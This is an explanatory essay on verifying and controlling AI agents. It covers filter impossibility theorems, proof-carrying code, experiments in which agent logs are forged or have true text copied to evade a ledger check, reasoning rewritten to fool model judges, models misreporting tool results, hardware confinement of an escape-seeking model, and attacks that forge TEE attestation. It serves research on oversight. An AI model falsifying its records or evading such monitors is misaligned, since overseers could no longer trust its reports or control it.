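Deciding which notes are harmless means judging their content rather than counting or matching it. The best-known limit on such judgements about programs is a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do, not how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

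The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any given program ever emails the journalist. For any program P, we can write a new program that simulates P inside a sealed environment, where P cannot send anything, and emails the journalist once P stops. The new program emails the journalist exactly when P stops, so we could use the checker to decide whether P stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

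The theorem rules out only a checker that always answers and is always right about every possible program. A checker can still verify some programs if it rejects any it cannot settle, though it will then reject some harmless ones. Engineers can also write programs so that their safety is easy to prove. The theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory. One can find out whether a program emails the journalist within its first million steps on a given input by running it in isolation for that many steps.

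A language model that writes at most 1,000 words is hard to check because it has so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, and testing can cover only a minute fraction of them. Rice's theorem is not the obstacle here, because the model always stops. The theorem matters more for agents that write and run their own programs, since a checkpoint may then have to evaluate almost any program.

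*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on text filters, which are separate programs that inspect a model's prompts or answers and block the harmful ones. The filter's builders can query the model but do not rely on its internal workings, as is common with commercial models.

Their main theorem concerns prompt filters. For any source that produces a wide variety of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of malicious prompts that can lead the model to give harmful answers. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these malicious prompts from the innocent ones. The theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but take a chosen amount of computing time to solve. Nobody has proved that they exist, though cryptographers have a well-known candidate based on the same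 kind of numbers as RSA encryption.

Limiting the filter's speed has a practical justification. If a filter needed as much computation as the model and understood prompts equally well, the company could use the filter's model for the work and discard the untrusted one. Ball and colleagues also consider models that cooperate with malicious users. In that setting, their results cover every filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for feasible computation, and rest on weaker assumptions, such as the existence of public-key encryption.

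Another theorem covers filters applied to a model's answers. For every model, there is a second model that runs about as fast and whose answers are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can tell the two models' answers apart, even one that runs longer than the models. Ball and colleagues also extend their results to filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

These theorems show that some models defeat all such filters. Nobody can therefore prove a low-compute external filter effective for every untrusted model, so a guarantee would have to use some knowledge about the particular model. The theorems do not show that a filter will fail on the models that companies sell. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived attacks in cryptography have often become real ones later. They conclude that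 safety "cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals". This seems right to me as a warning against relying on filters alone, but as a statement about all real systems it goes beyond the proofs.

The checkpoint can still enforce a list of permitted addresses, because it can read the address and the rule does not depend on what the email means. As Ball and colleagues note, filtering answers is trivial when harm is easy to recognise.

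### Hardware that runs only proven programs

Rice's theorem does not rule out a checkpoint that requires whoever supplies a program to also supply a proof that it is safe. The checkpoint then only has to verify the proof, rather than work out for itself whether the program is safe. George Necula developed this idea, called proof-carrying code, in the late 1990s. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes it the basis of the most ambitious plan for controlling AI through verification.

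For example, suppose a program must send files only to listed addresses. It tests whether the recipient is on the list, sends the file if so, and otherwise stops. The proof shows that on every path to the "send" command, the test comes first and nothing changes the recipient in between. The checker confirms each step of the proof. If someone inserts a line that replaces the recipient after the test, the old proof no longer fits the program, and no new proof can exist because the program now breaks the rule.

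Checking a proof is easy, even when finding it is extremely hard. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a verifier for the proof language Metamath that is about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. The result of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the program or why. A hostile superintelligence can no more produce a valid proof of a false statement than an honest programmer can.

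Requiring code to come with a proof avoids several of the earlier limits. A proof covers every possible run of a program, so it can show, for example, that the time suggested in an email never depends on the contract's price. Schneider left theorem provers out of his analysis because they can use information about all of a program's possible runs. The filtering theorems do not apply either, since the checker reads the code itself and rejects any that arrives without a proof.

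Under the plan, AI systems first discover useful algorithms and knowledge, then rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. Finally, a global standard requires powerful hardware and operating systems to run only code that comes with a proof that it meets the specification. Secure hardware would apply the same test to physical devices, so a DNA synthesiser or a drone would operate only after verifying that its instructions comply with a "provable contract". Tegmark and Omohundro use this term for a generalisation of the smart contracts that run on blockchains. They would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

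They argue that nothing else can guarantee control of a superintelligence. Part of their case rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, somebody can violate it, and a powerful AI may find out how. The inference is correct for a finite machine with a complete description, because checking every state would be a proof. But a machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ states, so a proof may exist and still be too long for anyone to write down. The lack of a *known* proof therefore does not show that a system has a flaw, although it is reasonable to suspect one in a large program.

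Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge several gaps in their proposal. They expect neural networks to be too messy to verify, so somebody would have to extract what a network has learned and turn it into conventional code. An AI might do this for itself, but perhaps only once it was as capable as a human, which some researchers would consider too late. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep writing the specifications, with help from AI. They recommend starting with easier requirements, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, and setting aside ones like "don't drive humanity extinct" for now.

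Their forecast about proofs has been more accurate than many from 2023. They reported that AI could prove 82.6 percent of a library of known theorems and expected rapid progress, and AI systems have since become very strong at formal proof. The harder parts of the plan are now writing the specification and describing the world it applies to.

### Mars landers, DNA and people

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the dangers of AI arise in the physical world. Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that the program had no internal faults of certain kinds, but it did not guarantee that the rover would land safely or even that the computer had no defective transistors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes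 around 20 percent of the failure risk to software. If verification had prevented every software failure, the failure rate would have dropped from about 50 to about 40 percent.

Biology is much harder to model than a landing. A proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would need a model of what the sequence does in a human body. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* cites a leading simulation from 2022, which covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and they are more complicated. The model would also need accurate data about the body's initial state. In 2024, researchers who had mapped about a millionth of a human brain needed 1.4 petabytes to store the result. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar criticism in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and compares the task to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

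Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, since it could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. He expects that any such guarantee would require continuous physical inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's keys, but they list proving that these sensors catch every possible attack as an unsolved problem.

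Omohundro has replied to the DNA example in a comment under a later post. He says that a biosafety board would compile a list of permitted sequences and the machine would provably refuse all others. The proposal, he says, never included an automatic judgement about which sequences are safe. Enforcing a list is far more feasible than automating that judgement, and it has the same structure as enforcing a list of permitted email addresses. It is also more modest than what the 2023 paper describes, which is AI that would not synthesise designs unless they were "provably safe for humans". With a list, the board makes the biological judgement, and the proof shows only that the machine follows the list.

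Other replies concern a broader version of the plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that checks an AI's proposed outputs against both. Dickson describes its supporters as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe objects that this is unfair, because the specification can contain probabilities and the aim is a quantifiable limit on risk.

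Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers the objection about modelling in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that the guarantees concern a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that an inexact model can be useful as long as it contains no false claims. For example, a model can put a future temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value.

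Suppose an AI wants to run a heater in a tank that is now at 30 degrees and must not exceed 50. The model of the tank specifies only that the temperature rises by between one and three degrees per minute. The verifier approves a six-minute run, because the tank would reach at most 48 degrees. It refuses a seven-minute run, because the tank could reach 51, even if the true rate is two degrees per minute and the tank would have reached only 44. An inexact model therefore sometimes makes the verifier refuse a safe plan. But if the temperature can in fact rise by four degrees per minute, the tank could reach 54 degrees in six minutes, and the proof's conclusion is false even though it follows validly from the model.

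The dispute is therefore about whether people can find limits that are certain to hold and still narrow enough to permit useful work. Engineers often can for heaters, trains and parts of aviation. A commenter under Ammann's post asks how anyone could do so for human psychology, which a capable AI might exploit by talking to people. Another commenter calls the programme "vaporware", and a supporter answers that it was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way to test it. The question about psychology seems more serious to me, because a claim about how people might respond to a persuasive message is certain to be true only if it allows for almost any response. A verifier that relied on such a claim would have to refuse nearly every message.

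## Experiments on agent logs: who can check the record

When nobody can prove in advance that an agent's actions will be harmless, someone has to find out afterwards what it did, usually from the log its harness wrote. *Hearsay* tested whether a person who was absent can check such a log. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct does not count as proof.

### The runs and the readers

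The researchers tested five harnesses for programming agents on 14 software repairs. Eight of the tasks recreate faults from real production incidents in small repositories with invented data, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real bugs. Three of the harnesses (aider, cline and opencode) are products that programmers use, and two (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) are research tools. The researchers ran each harness twice on every task using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs of at most seven minutes each. They repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, then ran 84 more with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

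Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then read the records one at a time. With each harness record, the researchers supplied the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code. The models listed the steps the agent had taken, named the fault it had worked on, judged whether anyone had altered the record, and quoted the passages they relied on. Thirty-three human volunteers did parts of the same work.

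The researchers wrote down their procedures and predictions before each experiment. Of the 59 predictions for the later experiments, 45 held as written, and the paper lists every one that failed. Writing them down first matters because part of the study tests checking software, and rules that someone adjusts after seeing the data can look more accurate than they are.

### Sixteen frameworks and their only writer

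The study includes an audit of 16 agent frameworks with public source code, among them OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the five harnesses from the experiment. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen keep no append-only log. The other three write their own, and one of these adds a checksum that it also computes itself.

Language models did most of the auditing. Claude examined each framework three times and had to quote a file and line for every verdict, and DeepSeek repeated the exercise. They agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks. DeepSeek gave the other, aider, partial credit, but human judges agreed with Claude. Two annotators also checked a sample of 33 verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26. That was one short of the 80 percent the researchers had required, so the study makes no claims about those properties. Others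 can check the main finding because the code is public, and a single counterexample would refute it. The finding does not extend to closed products such as Claude Code, which the audit left out.

To test what a hash chain would add, the researchers modified aider to falsify its record during the run. In 14 runs, it left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model never wrote, claiming that the agent had rerun every test and all had passed. A hash chain over the record verified in all 28 runs, because nobody changed the entries after aider wrote them. Zhao's completeness proof predicts this result for the omissions but does not cover the invented paragraphs, because it assumes that a harness never makes up entries.

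One harness, SWE-agent, lost part of its record without any interference. It accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5, rejections of this and one similar kind occurred in 19 of 28 runs. The saved records are missing 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent. Of these, 21 came in replies with several calls, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent does not accept, and two are unexplained.

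These gaps hide what the model tried to do, which an investigator looking for attempted misconduct would want to know. They don't hide any file changes, because SWE-agent did not carry out the calls it refused. Among the 365 unaltered records from all the runs, the researchers found 33 that look complete but would mislead a reader, 31 from SWE-agent and two from aider.

### What the readers noticed

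Given the record, Claude named the fault in 91 percent of the first 140 runs, DeepSeek in 81 percent and Gemini in 74 percent. None of them exceeded 17 percent when given only the final code. Five human readers, by majority vote, named the fault in 11 of 14 runs. Claude still named the fault in 86 percent of runs when the researchers replaced the harness's own account with what the sandbox had captured from outside, so that account was less important than the earlier figures suggest.

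The models overstated how much of their evidence was corroborated. A mechanical rule traced each quotation to its author and counted it as corroborated unless it came from the agent's own words. Claude put its corroborated share at 87 percent, but the share under the rule was 69 percent. For DeepSeek the figures were 94 and 48 percent, and for Gemini 96 and 41 percent. Even this rule is lenient, because it also counts tool output that the harness filed. Only 16 to 22 percent of the quotations came from a source outside the harness, all from the two items that the researchers had supplied.

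The researchers then copied 115 records and, in each copy, removed an entry, rewrote one (for instance, turning a failed test into a passed one) or added one for something that never happened. They refined their method over five rounds, until Claude, shown both versions side by side, could no longer pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. The results below therefore apply to fairly careful forgeries.

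| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% | 43.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 41.7% | 43.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% | 28.7 points |
| People, majority of three | 36.5% | 9.6% | 26.9 points |

Gemini caught the most forgeries, but it also distrusted two in five honest records, and the difference between its detection rate and its false alarm rate is the same as Claude's. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why detection rates need this comparison. A model that saw only the user's request and the agent's final reply appeared to detect 34 to 76 percent of four types of fault. Those faults left the reply unchanged, so the model had received the same text as for the clean runs, and its detections were false alarms that happened to fall on faulty runs. When Mohammadi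 told it to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs, which was possible because the record of the steps was accurate.

False alarms are a bigger problem when forgeries are rare. If one record in 100 were altered, only about one in twelve of the records Claude flagged would be altered ones, given its detection and false-alarm rates in *Hearsay*.

Omissions were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Claude rejected all 14 records with the invented paragraph when asked that direct question, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted the paragraph as the agent's own report every time.

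A more capable reader might spot more inconsistencies, but not in an altered record that an honest run could equally have produced.

### A second record outside the harness

The study's remedy is a second writer, which keeps its own record of the run outside the harness's control. It works as follows:

1. A proxy between the harness and the model copies every request and every reply.
2. The sandbox logs every process that starts and every file that changes.
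3. Both logs go into an append-only, hash-chained ledger, and a public service timestamps its latest entry.
4. After the run, software compares the ledger with the harness's record. Anything that only the ledger contains is a possible omission, and anything that only the record contains is a possible invention or rewrite.

The mechanism takes about 230 lines of code. Each record format also needs 15 to 26 lines to split the record into comparable pieces, and most formats need exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes to the record without sending it to the model.

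| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged for inventions or rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which aider falsified its own record | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered copies from the Claude runs, compared with their originals | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Altered copies from the DeepSeek runs, read one at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exemptions added later |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
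| GPT-5.5 runs on cline and opencode, with the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 runs provide the best evidence. On the Claude runs, the software could compare each forgery with the original, which a real auditor would not have. On the DeepSeek runs, it read each record alone, but the researchers added exemptions after seeing the records, so the single false alarm is not a fair estimate of the false-alarm rate. The researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the GPT-5.5 runs.

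The software flagged none of 84 clean records, but so would a check that never raised an alarm. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 clean records with ledgers from different runs, and the software flagged every one. The sample of 84 is still small, since a check with a true false-alarm rate of 3.5 percent would flag none of 84 independent records about one time in twenty.

The search for omissions flagged missing tool calls in 15 of the 84 clean records, and SWE-agent had in fact dropped those calls. Nobody had planted this fault, and the researchers discovered it only by comparing the two records.

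Giving readers the ledger helped much less than comparing it mechanically. On the Claude runs, access to the ledger changed how often readers named the fault by about two percentage points or less. Much of what they quoted from the ledger was again the agent's own words.

### Forgeries that the comparison missed

One of the two forgeries missed on the three-harness GPT-5.5 runs changed the final test result from "failed" to "passed". The proxy normally receives each result when the harness sends it back to the model, but this run ended before the harness sent the last one. The sandbox records only whether the test process reported success or failure, and the text comparison does not use that information. Other missed forgeries were in a user prompt or a database field that the rules do not read, or they repeated text already in the ledger.

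An attacker who knows the rules can exploit such gaps. The researchers gave DeepSeek the rules, the exemptions and the ledger entries, and asked it to add one false entry to each of 100 records without detection. The software detected all 65 entries with new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record, because it checked only whether the model had written the sentence at some point. An attacker could therefore copy an agent's "all tests pass" from early in a run, when it was true, to a point after a change that broke something.

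After the first 50 attempts, the researchers changed one line so that repeated text needed its own match in the ledger. The revised check caught all 50 attempts in the second round, even though the attacker knew about the change. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from cline, neither of which the original check had flagged.

A harness can also give the model false results. In 14 runs, the researchers made mini-swe-agent replace a failing test's output with passing output before it reached the model or the record, so the proxy logged the false result. The replacement took effect in 11 runs, and in all 11 the sandbox's process log revealed the change, because the test process had reported a failure. This check raised no false alarms in 14 control runs.

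The same experiment shows that a ledger can make a reader's judgment less accurate. The agent repaired the fault in 12 of the 14 runs despite the false test results. In the other two, Claude correctly judged from the harness's record that the fault remained. When Claude also received the ledger, it wrongly concluded both times that the agent had repaired the fault.

All these results assume that the ledger's operator is honest and that the harness cannot bypass the ledger. To prevent bypassing in the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave each harness a network whose only exit was the proxy, and no run made an outside connection. To check the operator's honesty, they obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the three-harness runs, which matched the ledger byte for byte. The provider returned copies of only 72 percent of the calls for cline and 74 percent for opencode.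 A provider's copy is also less useful when the same company makes the model and runs the agent, as in a laboratory's internal tests, because the operator may control both records.

The runs lasted minutes and used one machine. An agent that works for days across email, a browser and a bank account has many more points where a second writer would be needed. Outside services could cover some of these points by issuing receipts like those in Figuera's design, if they agreed to do so.

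### Tests of other recorders and receipts

Most other 2026 evaluations of agent logs concern a different adversary, who tampers with honest entries after the recorder has written them. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the Agent Flight Recorder against this adversary by attacking simulated logs of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain log exposed none of the attacks. A hash chain exposed edits and deletions at every position except the last entry, and grouping the events into Merkle trees exposed them there too. Only the values published on a blockchain exposed a log that had split into two versions.

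These tests confirm that the software catches what it should according to the proofs about logs. They provide little evidence about agents, because a program generated the events. If a falsified harness like the one in *Hearsay* supplied the events, the recorder would seal the invented paragraph along with everything else.

The recorder's structured format made the relevant policy check easier to find in a simulated prompt injection, a benefit unrelated to cryptography. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured entries returned only the correct one. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted the incident and wrote the queries themselves, so investigators of a real incident might benefit less.

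Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, considers a signer who has a valid key but signs something false. CATP decides whether Claude Code or Codex may make a tool call, records the decision, and can later issue a signed receipt for it. Zhou signed receipts that contradicted their log entries, for example by stating a different decision. The verifier accepted five such contradictions because it checked the signature but did not compare all the copied fields with the log. It rejected the same receipts once Zhou added the missing comparisons.

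Zhou also found that information was lost before anything was signed. The Codex adapter joined the parts of a command with spaces before computing the hash. A command to delete one file named "old report" could therefore have the same hash as a command to delete two files, "old" and "report", and no later check of the receipt can distinguish them.

Several studies separate altered receipts from missing or misleading ones:

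- *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tested receipts for messages between organisations. The verifier rejected all 700 inconsistent receipts despite their valid signatures. It accepted missing receipts 100 times, always under a setting that made receipts optional.
- In *ClaimReceipt* (2026), removing the last of 30 final receipts left a chain that still verified. The verifier noticed the gap because the evaluators had issued 30 tickets before the runs began. This works for a planned evaluation, but nobody knows in advance how many actions an office agent will take in a month.
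- *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) reports that its verifier rejected all 144 structural changes to sealed records. By design, it accepted all 16 misleadingly worded claims, because it checks the receipt's integrity rather than whether the evidence supports the claim.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) trusts the harness but not the model. The harness signs a receipt for each tool call, and software compares the model's statements with these receipts. If a model reports five emails when the search returned three, the receipt shows the error. In 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages, the system detected 91 percent of the false statements and raised false alarms on 4 percent of the honest responses. It is a useful defence against a model that misreports its work, but it cannot detect false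 data supplied by the harness or the tool, because the model's statement and the receipt will agree.

### What logging costs

The measured delays are short compared with the time an agent spends waiting for a model or a network. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) and *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) both give 50 to 500 milliseconds for a typical network call, and the cryptography in both takes less than one millisecond.

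| Operation | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one event with hashes and Merkle trees | 0.05 ms | Bindschaedler and colleagues |
| Creating one digital signature | 0.10 ms | *Authenticated Workflows* |
| Checking credentials for one tool call and adding it to a ledger | 0.62 ms | *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* |
| Passing one model call through the second writer's proxy | 0.5 to 1.2 ms | *Hearsay* |
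| Comparing one response with its tool receipts | 12 ms | Basu |
| Deciding on one tool call and recording the decision | 85 ms | Zhou |
| Verifying one receipt afterwards | 174 ms | Zhou |

The studies used different machines and timed different amounts of work, so the table does not rank them. Checks that interpret text take much longer than the cryptographic operations. *Authenticated Workflows* reports 150 to 500 milliseconds for a check that uses a language model.

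Storage depends heavily on how the software saves the data. Each entry in the Agent Flight Recorder takes 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log. The ledger in *Hearsay* took 2.78 times as much space as the records it checks, because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the second writer saved each version. It needs to hold only 1.08 times as much data as those records.

Publishing to a blockchain less often costs less but leaves more of the log open to rewriting. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network and projected the fees for 100,000 events at one event per second. On a low-fee network, publishing every ten events would cost $22.95 and leave at most about ten seconds of the log unprotected. Publishing every 1,000 events would cost 23 cents, but an attacker could rewrite up to 17 minutes of the log. On the main Ethereum network,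 the same two options would cost $68,850 and about $689.

### Harmful actions in accurate records

Comparing two records cannot detect harm that both describe correctly. If the agent emails contract.pdf to a journalist and both the harness and the second writer log the journalist's address, the software reports nothing. Somebody still has to read the record and recognise that the address is wrong.

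That reader may trust the agent's explanation too much. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers rewrote agents' reasoning but left the actions and their results unchanged. Across 800 runs of web tasks, the rewritten reasoning raised the false-positive rate of model judges by up to 90 percent. Invented signs of progress misled the judges more than changes in style did. If an agent wrote such reasoning itself, a second writer would record it exactly, and the comparison would show no discrepancy.

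None of these experiments measured whether keeping a better record leads agents to do less harm. The tasks in *Hearsay* were ordinary repairs. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated harmful incidents to see whether investigators could find the relevant entries, and Brömme's proposal for a black box has no empirical evaluation. In Zhou's test, two real coding agents obeyed eight scripted decisions to allow or block an action, but Zhou does not claim that an allowed action is harmless. The clearest reduction comes from Kodathala's gateway, which kept every tested attack from reaching a tool by refusing the calls. Its hash-chained log played no part in the result.

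A log could reduce harm indirectly if it helped people stop a misbehaving agent sooner or fix a fault before it recurred. To measure this, researchers would have to give agents real opportunities to cause harm, keep an independent record for only some of them, and count the harmful actions in both groups. Researchers would need a separate test for deterrence, because an independent record can't deter an agent that doesn't know about it.

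## Laboratory attacks on hardware isolation and on the cryptography beneath it

An independent record of an agent's actions is useful only if the operator cannot tamper with the software that writes it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) should prevent such tampering even on a machine the operator owns, and the same hardware could protect a gateway's signing key or a model's weights. Encrypted computation can hide data from the machine's owner without special chips, but it is far slower. A TEE's protection depends on how the manufacturer built the chip, and between October 2025 and June 2026 researchers published several attacks that defeat this protection.

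### Keeping the owner out and keeping the program in

Shielding a program in a TEE can conflict with confining it in a sandbox. If a harmful model runs in a perfect TEE on a rented server, the server's owner cannot inspect its memory, and common diagnostic tools stop working. Asad and Grunseid report that, to prevent leaks, NVIDIA's profiler disables its own tracing in protected mode and the chip restricts fine-grained timers. Whoever launched the TEE can build monitoring into it, but the server's owner then has to rely on that person's monitoring.

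Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, work out what it would take to confine a deployed model that may study its surroundings to find a way out. An ordinary hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and controls their access to hardware, shares processor cores and caches with the programs it supervises, which can leak information about the hypervisor to the model. Guillotine therefore runs the model and the hypervisor on separate sets of cores, and the model's cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor can pause the model, read and change its memory, and cut its power.

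Guillotine also locks the model's memory so that the model cannot add new machine code. This would not stop an agent that writes scripts for an interpreter already in memory, because the processor treats a script as data.

The model can reach the outside world only through channels called ports. To email contract.pdf, it writes a request into a shared area of memory and signals the hypervisor. The hypervisor logs and examines the request. If it accepts the request, it operates the network card itself.

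The design has six levels of isolation, from normal operation to destroying the hardware by fire or flooding. Five of the seven administrators must agree to relax the isolation, but any three can tighten it. If a model persuades four administrators to release it, the other three can still block the release and cut it off. If the hypervisor and the administrators' console lose contact, the system powers down and disconnects its cables.

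Guillotine has been designed but not prototyped. It leaves the hardest decision, whether the model is misbehaving, to a separate detector that Mickens and colleagues treat as a black box that has to be right. Ball and colleagues' theorems on the limits of external filters do not rule out such a detector, because it can read the model's internal state, but nobody has built one that reliably recognises harmful intentions. If the detector misses a wrong address, the hypervisor will send contract.pdf to the journalist.

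Mickens and colleagues also use attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software a machine has loaded. Before anyone loads a model, the control terminal checks that the chips and the hypervisor are genuine, and a regulator could later ask for the same evidence. Attestation would help confine the model by showing that the sandbox is in place.

### From measurement to the release of keys

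Suppose a company wants to run its model on a rented server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. It uses a confidential virtual machine, which is a complete operating system inside a TEE. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, describe the processor's part of the attestation, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstruct the GPU's part. Together, the process works as follows:

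1. The server's management software creates the virtual machine. The customer does not trust this software, so a protected Intel module hashes the machine's components.
2. The virtual machine requests a report of these measurements. It can add data of its own, such as a random number from the customer, which shows that the report is recent. The processor protects the report with a keyed hash.
3. A small protected program from Intel checks the keyed hash and signs the report, so that outsiders can verify it.
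4. The GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings. Its signing key derives from an identity key that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture.
5. The customer follows one chain of certificates to Intel and another to NVIDIA, then compares the measurements with the expected values.
6. If everything matches, the customer sends the key that decrypts the model's weights. The GPU also releases the keys for its encrypted connection to the processor only after the attestation succeeds.

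Outsiders cannot easily check how well the GPU enforces its part of the isolation. Most of NVIDIA's firmware is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to infer what its components do by intercepting messages and comparing them with patents. The GPU also has to hold code and data unencrypted in its own memory while it works on them, and relies on the chip's packaging to keep people from reading them.

| Claim | Does a valid report support it? |
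|---|---|
| The virtual machine started from this exact image | Yes, if the signing keys are secret and the hardware works as designed |
| A genuine NVIDIA GPU is in its protected mode | Yes, under the same conditions |
| The published source code produced this image | Only if outsiders can rebuild the image and get the same hash |
| The machine is in a guarded data centre | No, unless the operator separately signs for its location |
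| The customer's connection ends at this machine | Not from the report alone |
| The software has no exploitable faults | No |
| The model will do no harm | No |

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at a company that uses TEEs, gives an example of why measurements don't show where a server is. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anybody with a suitable Intel server could run it in a basement, and the measurements would match those from Google's data centre. Google doesn't publish the firmware's source code, so customers can check that they have the intended firmware but cannot easily tell what it does.

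SC Magazine UK reports a separate flaw, in attested connections, through which a client can verify a genuine server but encrypt its data to a malicious one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

### Attesting to what a model was trained on

An ordinary report identifies software, but a regulator may want to know which data a company trained a model on or how the model scored on a test. PAL\*M extends attestation to properties like these. The TEE runs the training or the test, hashes the inputs and outputs, and includes the hashes in its signed report. The company can then prove a test score without revealing the model's weights.

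Training data complicate this because they are often too large for protected memory and stay on an ordinary disk, where the server's owner could alter them. The training software also reads them in random order, which would change an ordinary hash of the whole sequence. PAL\*M therefore uses a multiset hash, which depends only on which records the software read and how often. In a toy version, records with the values 5, 9 and 12 have the hash 26, their sum, in any order. A real multiset hash uses numbers so large that nobody can feasibly find different records with the same hash.

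Chantasantitam and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 11 percent for common operations on an H100. They checked the protocol with the automated prover Tamarin. Their proof assumes that the hardware keeps its keys secret, and they exclude attacks that tap the memory connections.

As with proofs of inference, an attested score is only as informative as the test. If the evaluators never gave the model a chance to leak a file, the score doesn't show whether it would leak one.

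### Where the overhead on Blackwell GPUs comes from

Asad and Grunseid measured overheads of about 1 to 3 percent for well-configured inference on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs. They found that the GPU's arithmetic slows only slightly and that most of the delay comes from communication.

Each command that the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. In one test, a model needed about 185 commands for each step of text generation, and the added delay accounts for nearly all of the increase from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds per step. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay.

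The other overhead arises when GPUs exchange data over encrypted links, which reduced bandwidth by roughly 10 to 18 percent. How much this slows a model depends on how the operator divides the work. On eight GPUs serving one large model, the overhead was 14.4 percent for replies of 256 tokens but only about 1 percent for replies of 2,048, because the GPUs exchange much of their data while processing the prompt.

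The researchers work at Confidential.ai, which probably has an interest in low overhead figures. But they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine, and others can repeat that comparison. Performance is therefore a weak reason to avoid TEEs for inference, though it is harder to determine whether TEEs protect anything.

### The attacks and the assumptions they broke

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed a device between a server's memory and its motherboard to read the data passing between them. The processor encrypts everything it stores in memory, but newer server TEEs use deterministic encryption, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. By recognising repeated values, they recovered a key that Intel's attestation relies on, from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers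 avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the newer design protects up to a terabyte.

With that key, they could sign false reports for any software, on any processor. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer's GPU as their own. One of the applications they broke serves a language model. It passed attestation while running without TEE protection, so a customer who checked every certificate would have sent confidential prompts to an unprotected machine.

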